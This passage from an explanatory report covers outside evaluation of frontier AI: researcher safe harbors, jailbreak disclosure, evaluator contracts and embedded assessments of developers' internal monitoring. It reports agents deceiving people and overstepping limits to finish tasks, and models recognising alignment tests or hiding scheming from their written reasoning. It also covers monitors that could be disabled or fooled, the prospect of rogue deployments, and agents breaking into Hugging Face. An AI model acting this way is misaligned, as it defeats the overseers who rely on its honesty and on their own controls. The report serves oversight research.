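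Thirty days is also a long time in this field. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released five new models between them in three weeks. A researcher who won an appeal after a month might regain access only after newer models had made the one they were studying less relevant.

### Reporting flaws, and the comparison with software security

Both safe harbors borrow from software security, where companies and researchers disputed the same questions for decades. Many software companies now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and how to report what they find. If a flaw affects several companies, a neutral body can coordinate the repair. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has taken reports since 1988. It contacts the affected companies and publishes an advisory once they have fixed the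 flaw, so no single company can suppress the finding.

The comparison with software security research is imperfect. A security researcher can often buy a program and take it apart on their own computer, but most frontier models run only on the developer's servers. A software bug usually either exists or doesn't, while a model may give a dangerous answer once in ten tries or once in ten thousand. The same attack also often works on several companies' models, which is less common with ordinary software.

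*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal built around these differences. The full paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, has 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. It proposes that researchers file a standard flaw report that names the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy it violates. For a harmful output, the report should also state how often it appears in response to relevant prompts. Developers can then prioritise frequent failures over rare ones, and outsiders can later test whether a repair worked.

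Under the paper's proposal, developers would accept reports of more than security flaws, allow anonymous reports, keep in touch with the reporter while working on a fix, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. Many companies offer only an email address for reports. The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, an AI counterpart to CERT/CC. The center would send each report to every developer, app maker or hosting service the flaw affects, and decide how long to wait before making the flaw public.

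Without such a system, Longpre and Appel write, many researchers either report nothing or tell one company and leave the others exposed. In July 2026 some of the same people released a working demonstration called FLARE-AI. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe it as a website where a person fills in six required fields and up to 30 optional ones to produce a report ready to send to everyone concerned. They estimate that reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. At its release, FLARE-AI could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

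A reporting system doesn't by itself protect the researchers who use it. If a researcher has to break the terms of service to find a flaw, a good report with their name on it is also evidence against them, which is presumably why the 2025 proposal includes both anonymous filing and a safe harbor.

### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Protections have since improved, but unevenly.

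Among the companies in the 2024 comparison, OpenAI still comes closest to a full legal safe harbor, through its 2024 extension to academic safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws), launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which gives companies ready-made wording to authorise and protect good-faith tests of AI systems. The wording protects researchers only when a company adopts it, and HackerOne's announcement did not name a frontier developer that had signed up.

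Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) is the best account of what happens when someone has a flaw to report. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers. In August 2026, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a definite way to report them.

For jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the authorized route is a bounty program. The company has to accept the researcher, who then signs a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In return for permission to test, and possibly a payment, the researcher lets the developer control what the researcher can publish. It isn't clear whether participants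 may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model very differently. Anyone can report one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, though the company pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up this channel after the US government had acted against Fable 5 over a reported cyber jailbreak. They are guessing at the motive, but the timing supports their explanation. The channel also shows that a developer can allow open reporting on at least one dangerous subject.

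Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Google says it excludes them because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers to receive reports through the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe an attack method or track a report.

No US statute specifically protects adversarial research on AI models. The Justice Department's policy covers security work, but a later administration could withdraw that policy. As of late 2026, a researcher who wants to attack the safeguards of a leading model can ask the company for permission, join a program with conditions, or proceed without permission and rely on the company to tolerate it.

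### Four test cases

Suppose a chemistry student gets a released model to write usable instructions for making a toxic gas. She has probably broken the company's rules twice, by defeating a safeguard and by producing forbidden content. A legal safe harbor would prevent the company from suing her as long as she reported the flaw and kept the details private. A technical safe harbor would probably protect her account if she had registered the project. If she hadn't, the company could suspend her first and hear her appeal later. The rules that Longpre and colleagues list require researchers to delete other people's personal data but not hazardous instructions, though that requirement would be easy to add.

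A researcher protected by a safe harbor would still need someone to read her report. Barton-Cooper got an automated reply when he emailed what is now SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. His email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

A reporter who tests whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice has no laboratory or supervisor, and may have no interest in helping the company fix anything before the story runs. The legal safe harbor could cover her, because it depends only on conduct. The technical one probably wouldn't, unless the list of recognised institutions included newsrooms. The 90-day rule would hinder her less than the good-faith requirement, since she could report the failure without explaining how to trigger it. Embarrassing a company can promote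 safety, but a company with sole discretion to judge good faith might disagree, and Anthropic could cite its clause about reputational harm. Southen's suspensions and OpenAI's hacking allegation against the *Times* both arose from work that was bad for the company and had nothing to do with weapons.

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic cut off API access to Claude for OpenAI, a rival developer, a move that became public on 1 August. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal testing tools. According to Notebookcheck, Anthropic relied on terms that forbid customers to reverse-engineer Claude or use it to "build a competing product or service".

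OpenAI had tested Claude against its own models on coding, writing and safety-related prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. The results helped OpenAI compare the models' behavior and make adjustments, according to the *WIRED* report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI called this testing industry standard and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", as The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* also reports.

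The exception is sensible, but it depends on the purpose of a test, and a test can have more than one. Comparing how Claude and GPT-5 respond to talk of suicide is a safety evaluation, but it also helps a company that wants GPT-5 to respond better than Claude. A safe harbor could instead restrict how a rival uses the outputs, allowing it to publish a comparison or report a flaw but not to train a model on the answers. That restriction would be hard to enforce inside another company. But rivals are among the few outsiders with the money and skill to test a frontier model thoroughly, so excluding them would lose some of the best evidence. Anthropic currently both grants the exception and decides what it covers.

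Longpre and colleagues argue that a legal safe harbor gives nothing to an attacker posing as a researcher, because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. This is convincing, since someone who plans to use malware already risks prison and won't be swayed by a developer waiving its contract claims.

The technical safe harbor carries more risk, since it may keep an attacker's account open while the attacker works. Suppose a developer flags 10,000 accounts in a month for seeking information about weapons, and 100 belong to genuine researchers. If anyone could keep an account by claiming to be a researcher, the holders of the other 9,900 would have a reason to make that claim. If they also needed a registered project, perhaps 85 accounts would match one, 80 held by researchers and five by impostors. Staff could then look closely at those 85 accounts instead of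 all 10,000 and phone the universities concerned. They might still miss an impostor, and the 20 researchers who hadn't registered would have to appeal.

An attacker may need only one useful answer, and a review that catches him days later doesn't take it back. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping its filters on when it protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers who study safeguards need the filters on anyway. Those who want to measure what a model could do without filters need a different kind of access, and the developer has good reason to vet them before granting it.

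### Objections and replies

Developers are also concerned about the cost of reviewing registrations and appeals, and their access programs already seem to have backlogs. Longpre and colleagues reply that universities and nonprofits would do much of the review in exchange for wider access. That seems optimistic about universities, which would be taking responsibility for misuse by people they may hardly know.

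Companies also worry about trade secrets. Standard disclosure policies restrict the publication of confidential material, but the more researchers a company admits, the harder it is to ensure they all comply. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this tension but do not resolve it. They also write that their proposals need fuller debate, with counterarguments and more evidence on the trade-offs, and that they considered only US law when drafting them.

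Google objects that reports of single jailbreaks are the wrong tool for a problem that takes years to solve. The objection has some merit, because a developer that fixes one jailbreak may face a slight variation of it the next week. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. Even if Google is right that single reports are the wrong tool for fixing jailbreaks, they would still help outsiders judge how well the safeguards work. That is a reason for the public to want the reports, but it may make a company less willing to accept them.

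Another objection, which companies are less likely to raise in public, is that acknowledging a report creates a record that the developer knew about the danger. A victim's lawyers could later use that record to argue negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this explains some of developers' silence. A promise not to sue researchers would not reduce this legal risk, and might increase it by bringing in more reports.

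None of these proposals would give researchers access to models they can't already use. Longpre and colleagues limit theirs to publicly released systems, and describe the technical safe harbor as a precondition for earlier or deeper access "should companies offer" it. Even the best possible safe harbor would not have let the chemistry student test Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to approved American organisations, or the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI kept for trusted testers. She also could not have tested either model in the weeks when only the developer's staff were using it. Outsiders other than government institutes usually need a contract with the company to test a model at that stage.

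## Contracts between companies and outside evaluators

Private evaluators such as METR get early models and internal documents under terms agreed with the developer, and do most of their work from their own offices. The developer invites the evaluator, and both sign a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator then has a few days or weeks with the material, and the developer usually reads the results before the public does.

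METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a timeline of one such project. On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave a small team at METR its draft report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The team asked more than two dozen questions, mostly in a shared chat channel, and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report by 3 March. METR updated the review and submitted it for Anthropic's approval the next day, then published it on 12 March.

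Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends confidentiality as a way to prevent misuse and protect trade secrets, and treats details of computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also leak information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

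A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. This overlap has led to disputes and redactions, a person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters. For example, competitors would like to know how much more computing power a developer used on its latest model than on the one before. An evaluator needs the same figure to judge whether safety evidence about the old model still applies.

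### Four powers over a report

A contract can let the developer approve, redact, or comment on a report, or withdraw from the project. Many contracts grant several of these powers.

METR needed Anthropic's approval to publish its March, May and October 2026 reviews of the company's risk reports, so Anthropic could have blocked any of them. A published review shows only that Anthropic didn't block that review, not whether it blocked others. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the March and May reviews that they were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if either had never appeared. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 report, also needs approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

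How a redaction affects readers depends on whether the evaluator may tell them about it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. This right mattered for METR's accompanying study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: "Some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted." Readers can't check those findings, but they know the public evidence is incomplete.

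If the developer can only comment on a draft, the evaluator decides what to change. Comments can catch mistakes, but they can also gradually pressure an evaluator into giving in, especially if it hopes the developer will invite it back.

A contract that lets a developer withdraw before an evaluation is finished can prevent the evaluator from ever reaching a finding. If the developer instead blocks a finished report, the evaluator still knows what it said. If the contract lets the developer withdraw without public notice, readers won't learn that it took part.

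### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most ambitious evaluation under such terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

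METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, summarises the findings on means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity,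 the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but someone acting in place of an AI model could disable or fool some of it.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

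METR relied heavily on private information from the companies. Details of model design showed that none of the companies' best models could reason at length without writing the reasoning out, which made it more likely that monitors reading the chain of thought would catch a plot. METR says its access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. For some of the evidence, METR still relied on the companies' word, including that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

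A footnote to the report describes the terms unusually frankly. The companies had no right to approve the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Readers probably lost very little as a result, and the other terms matter more.

Any company could leave the project silently until it had approved the use of some of its private information. If a company with poor monitoring had left, METR's report would have made monitoring look better than it was among the companies that joined, and readers wouldn't have known. METR has not reported that any company left, but under these terms readers could not expect it to. The findings therefore apply to the four companies that stayed and are weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. Being able to leave also gave each company some leverage over METR during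 the project.

The companies could redact or anonymise their private information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective, and that a number of interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without notice. The published evidence for those claims is therefore weaker than the evidence METR had. This matters little to readers who trust METR's judgement, but those who want to check it cannot tell whether a thinly supported claim had further evidence that was redacted.

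METR also had a "relatively high bar" for resisting redactions, so its acceptance of one is weak evidence that the company had a good reason. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, by contrast, METR examined all five of Anthropic's redactions. It found them justified overall but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. That is reasonable, but METR doesn't mention a similar test for flattering claims, so a lack of criticism isn't evidence that a company did well. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore can't tell whether Google monitors its agents better than Meta does, which benefits whichever company had the weakest safeguards.

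METR says it made these choices, and offered the silent exit, because it needed strong working relationships with the companies. The process had no established template, and the companies were free to refuse. METR considers the result a "meaningful improvement" because it previously had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. It stands by its conclusions, but accepts that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and wants clearer disclosure standards next time.

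The arrangement seems reasonable for a first attempt. It produced a finding that was unflattering to four competing developers, and all four tolerated it. But the terms give much less assurance that METR would have published an equally unflattering finding about only one of them.

### Reviewing a developer's own case

METR chose the question and built the argument in the Frontier Risk Report, but when an evaluator reviews a developer's risk report, the developer does both and the evaluator checks whether the argument holds. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reviewer can test each claim and ask whether together they support the conclusion that risk is low.

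METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions about catastrophic risk while objecting to a good deal of the reasoning.

| Review published | Subject | METR agreed that | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk was very low | Opus 4 might have misaligned aims that never appeared in its written reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Risk was very low but not negligible | The model might recognise alignment tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of its abilities |
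| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Risk was very low | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research by Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Catastrophic risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

The May review shows that a word like "agreed" can leave out important details. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then counted all of them as negative.

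METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five had never directly given a negative answer. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant any probability below 50%. Fifteen employees could all have chosen "unlikely" even if each thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

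METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, so its agreement doesn't show that Anthropic's case was strong. METR couldn't have relied on evidence from public use for a model that Anthropic had kept for internal use.

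Anthropic planned to correct its account of the survey, so METR wrote a second version of its review without the objection to that account. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original. Publishing both was sensible because when a developer fixes its report during a review, the final review omits the criticism that led to the fix, and readers who see only that version may think the developer got more right the first time than it did.

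Evaluators can find problems by questioning a company as well as testing its model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. This mattered because a model under such pressure may learn to hide bad intentions from anyone reading its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator with access only to the model would have struggled to discover this.

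In August 2026, Anthropic similarly discovered an incident it had missed while gathering records for METR about cyber evaluations in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth.

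Reviewers can still check only some of what they receive. In 2025 METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had spoken to only one before publishing. The next year, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Evaluators who have only a report can find bad arguments in it more easily than missing facts. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

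The developer also decides which dangers its report covers. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic's August report left cyberattacks out of its core threat models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, questions whether outsiders are ready to "verify" or "audit" safety claims. She argues that companies don't usually make standardised claims that someone could cleanly prove false, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR similarly complained that the Opus 4.6 report contained few testable predictions about the long tasks the model could complete.

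### Money, choice and access

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. In August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that in six months it had raised commitments of around $71 million. A company that dislikes a report can't cut off this money, which is about seven times CAISI's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years.

Anthropic can cut off METR's access, including any free use of its models. Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators exclude those that hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the operational criterion is hard for any evaluators of unreleased models to meet, because they rely on the developer for access. Commercial evaluators may have more at stake. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, whereas the nonprofits it was discussing pilots with would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and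 Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Developers choose their evaluators, and the developers' published safety policies do little to limit that choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Independent oversight was largely absent from the policies, which often used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important commitments. The scores cover only written policies, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score.

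Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, can request an outside review of a risk report, which could take some of this choice away from management. It had not requested one for the August report when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) was written.

An evaluator that loses access can still test released models, but it can't examine internal ones or ask staff to explain strange results. Its confidentiality agreement would presumably still bind it, so it couldn't freely publish what it already knew. The developer can invite another evaluator. One reader commented under METR's report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

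That is probably right most of the time. The balance changes somewhat once a developer has publicly promised outside evaluation, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September 2026, because dropping a well-known evaluator after a bad report would attract attention. The developer would avoid most of that attention if the evaluator left silently, but not if the project had been announced at the start. In autumn 2026, evaluators and developers were negotiating publication rights for more extensive access.

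### When rivals test each other

A competitor depends on the developer much less than a small nonprofit does. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its results on 27 August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The tests covered sycophancy, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety testing, among other things.

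Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own. It had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but did less well when testers tried to break their trained-in safeguards. On tests for scheming, the Claude models did especially well or especially badly, depending on the test.

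Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is fairly credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a rival. But both companies knew they were about to publish results about each other's models, which may have encouraged accuracy, politeness, or both.

A developer can end this arrangement as easily as any other. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude weeks before the results came out, though it promised to keep access open for safety evaluations. By the time the companies published, both had released newer models than the ones tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which they said were improvements. Neither company's results covered the unreleased models that the other was using internally.

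## Evaluators working inside the companies

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in early 2026, its team worked from the report and from answers Anthropic's staff gave in a shared chat channel. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work in the developer's offices and on its computers, with access to systems, staff and documents close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Jacob Charnock of the research institute GovAI published with seven colleagues in September 2026, suggests that evaluators should have the same access as the company's own staff who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers.

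### What evaluators can reach from inside

An evaluator who queries a copy of a model learns how that copy responds. The risks of internal deployment also depend on what tools and passwords the model's agents have, what monitors check their actions, and whether anyone reads the alerts in time to act. A developer could build a replica of this setup for outsiders, but the real one changes all the time, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the replica still matched.

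OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic. Yet the monitors that read agents' chains of thought did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Someone inside the company can examine what the unmonitored traffic contains, which an outsider can't learn from the percentage alone.

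Embedded evaluators can also test a model while it is still in training. During one phase of reinforcement learning, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. Someone who tested only the finished model would see the final rate but not the increase. Apollo Research has warned that a model may also learn to leave its scheming out of its written reasoning, so that evaluators could see the behaviour halfway through training but not in the released version.

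An evaluator working inside the company can also ask the people who run a safety system about its gaps, which they often know about but have never written down. After an incident, an evaluator who already has a laptop, a contract and some knowledge of the company's systems can start work at once.

### What developers stand to lose

Evaluators who work inside a company will learn things nobody meant to share. They overhear conversations, notice other teams' work, and hear worries that an employee hasn't taken to management. Some of this would be valuable to a competitor, and evaluators will still remember it even if they are bound by a confidentiality agreement.

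Developers can reduce the risk of evaluators leaking confidential information by logging what they open, seating them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before joining a rival. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, which often means sending access keys for an unreleased model over the internet.

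The legal risk is harder to reduce. If an evaluator finds that a monitoring system failed after the company had publicly praised it, a court might later order the findings to be handed over, just as a federal court ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests procedures for handling court orders, but says developers will have to bear much of the risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would be pointless.

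### Seven design questions

The paper sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle before they begin, with a recommended answer to each.

1. What do the evaluators examine? They should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models.
2. How do they gather information? They should use systems, staff and documents together, and check each against the others. The developer should grant requests by default and give its reasons when it refuses.
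3. How long do they stay? They should have a continuous presence.
4. When do assessments take place, if a continuous one isn't yet possible? The developer should hold them on a regular schedule, and again after serious incidents or major changes.
5. What terms apply? Both sides should agree in advance on access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection, including a promise not to sue evaluators for work within the agreed scope.
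6. What do they publish? They should publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer can redact sensitive details, but not a finding it merely dislikes, and should publish its plans for acting on the recommendations.
7. Who hears about serious problems? A named senior employee should answer for the company's response, and the board or a similar body should hear about anything serious or unresolved.

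The case for a continuous presence is that findings go out of date within weeks, as developers install new models and change what agents may do. A single visit at the developer's discretion may also give a skewed picture, because a company is more likely to invite evaluators when it expects a good result. The paper also considers unannounced visits, which inspectors use in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards. These would let evaluators see the company on an ordinary day, but vetting, laptops and supervision are hard to arrange without notice.

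Evaluators who share an office with staff for a year may start to see problems the way the staff do. Evaluators could rotate, but that requires more qualified people than the field has. An easier safeguard is to have colleagues outside the company review the findings.

The paper supports eventually letting evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, but leaves this out of its starting recommendations because developers who fear being reported to the authorities may not volunteer at all. That is a sensible concession for now, but it means that if a board ignores a warning, the evaluators' main recourse is to publish whatever the contract allows.

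### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR tried the approach first, in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. METR reported that the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Some of the agents' activity went unmonitored, and the monitors could miss misbehaviour in the activity they did cover. Anthropic fixed one of the gaps in less than 24 hours.

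METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far that embedding evaluators finds flaws other methods miss, though it comes from one person's work on part of one company's systems. METR's public account, part of its Frontier Risk Report, doesn't mention a check on whether staff reviewed the alerts promptly or describe what would have happened if Anthropic had declined to fix a problem. METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

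In October 2026 METR announced the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that also studies how to keep AI agents under control, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they also found a number of new vulnerabilities. Both companies had built their monitors with care and had good reason to test them, but one or two outsiders still found problems in three weeks that the companies had missed.

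### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigate on site. They planned to stay two days, but found gaps in the data, asked for more, and spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters.

The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used. This was too much for people to read in six days, so other AI agents did much of the work of explaining why the first ones had misbehaved, using about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators did not fully trust this work. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterwards that it was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

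The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed did not faithfully record what the agents had done. The investigators also had no direct access to data from the infrastructure involved.

The investigators concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. They could not query the main model, so they could not test this by putting it back in a similar situation, telling it how the scoring worked, and seeing whether it still tried to break out. They had to infer the agents' motives from records of a single episode, including what the agents had written about their own reasons.

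OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the project's scope and terms. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their conclusions, said they had removed nothing else important to them, and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Changes of emphasis alone can make a report noticeably gentler without making any of it false, and readers can't see the earlier draft.

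### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in September 2026 that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He promised them desks, company laptops, ongoing access, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They would be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could redact material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but could not redact findings for being unfavourable.

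On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not commit their companies to anything comparable.

OpenAI gave more detail on 22 September, when it published the four areas and seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle would give developers time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI also accepted that assessors should have "editorial independence". Delaying publication for repairs is reasonable when a report describes a security hole, since publishing early would help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a company broke its own rules, because publicity doesn't make the violation more dangerous.

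The White House accord, which both companies signed later that month, lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but does not specify how the reviews should work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company could honour it with a much weaker arrangement than Altman had promised.

Evaluators issued their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, endorsed embedded assessments on similar terms. It wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and refuse any payment that depends on the result.

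### Negotiating over publication

Two people familiar with the first contract talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The talks also covered measures to protect trade secrets, including having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the two people said Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October.

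Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there had been major redactions.

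These replies are narrower than they look. Anthropic's concerns evaluators it already knew, and OpenAI's concerns approval of the *full* text. Reuters also saw one existing contract under which an evaluator could be barred from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, the company hardly needs a separate right to approve the report.

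### Anthropic's three tiers

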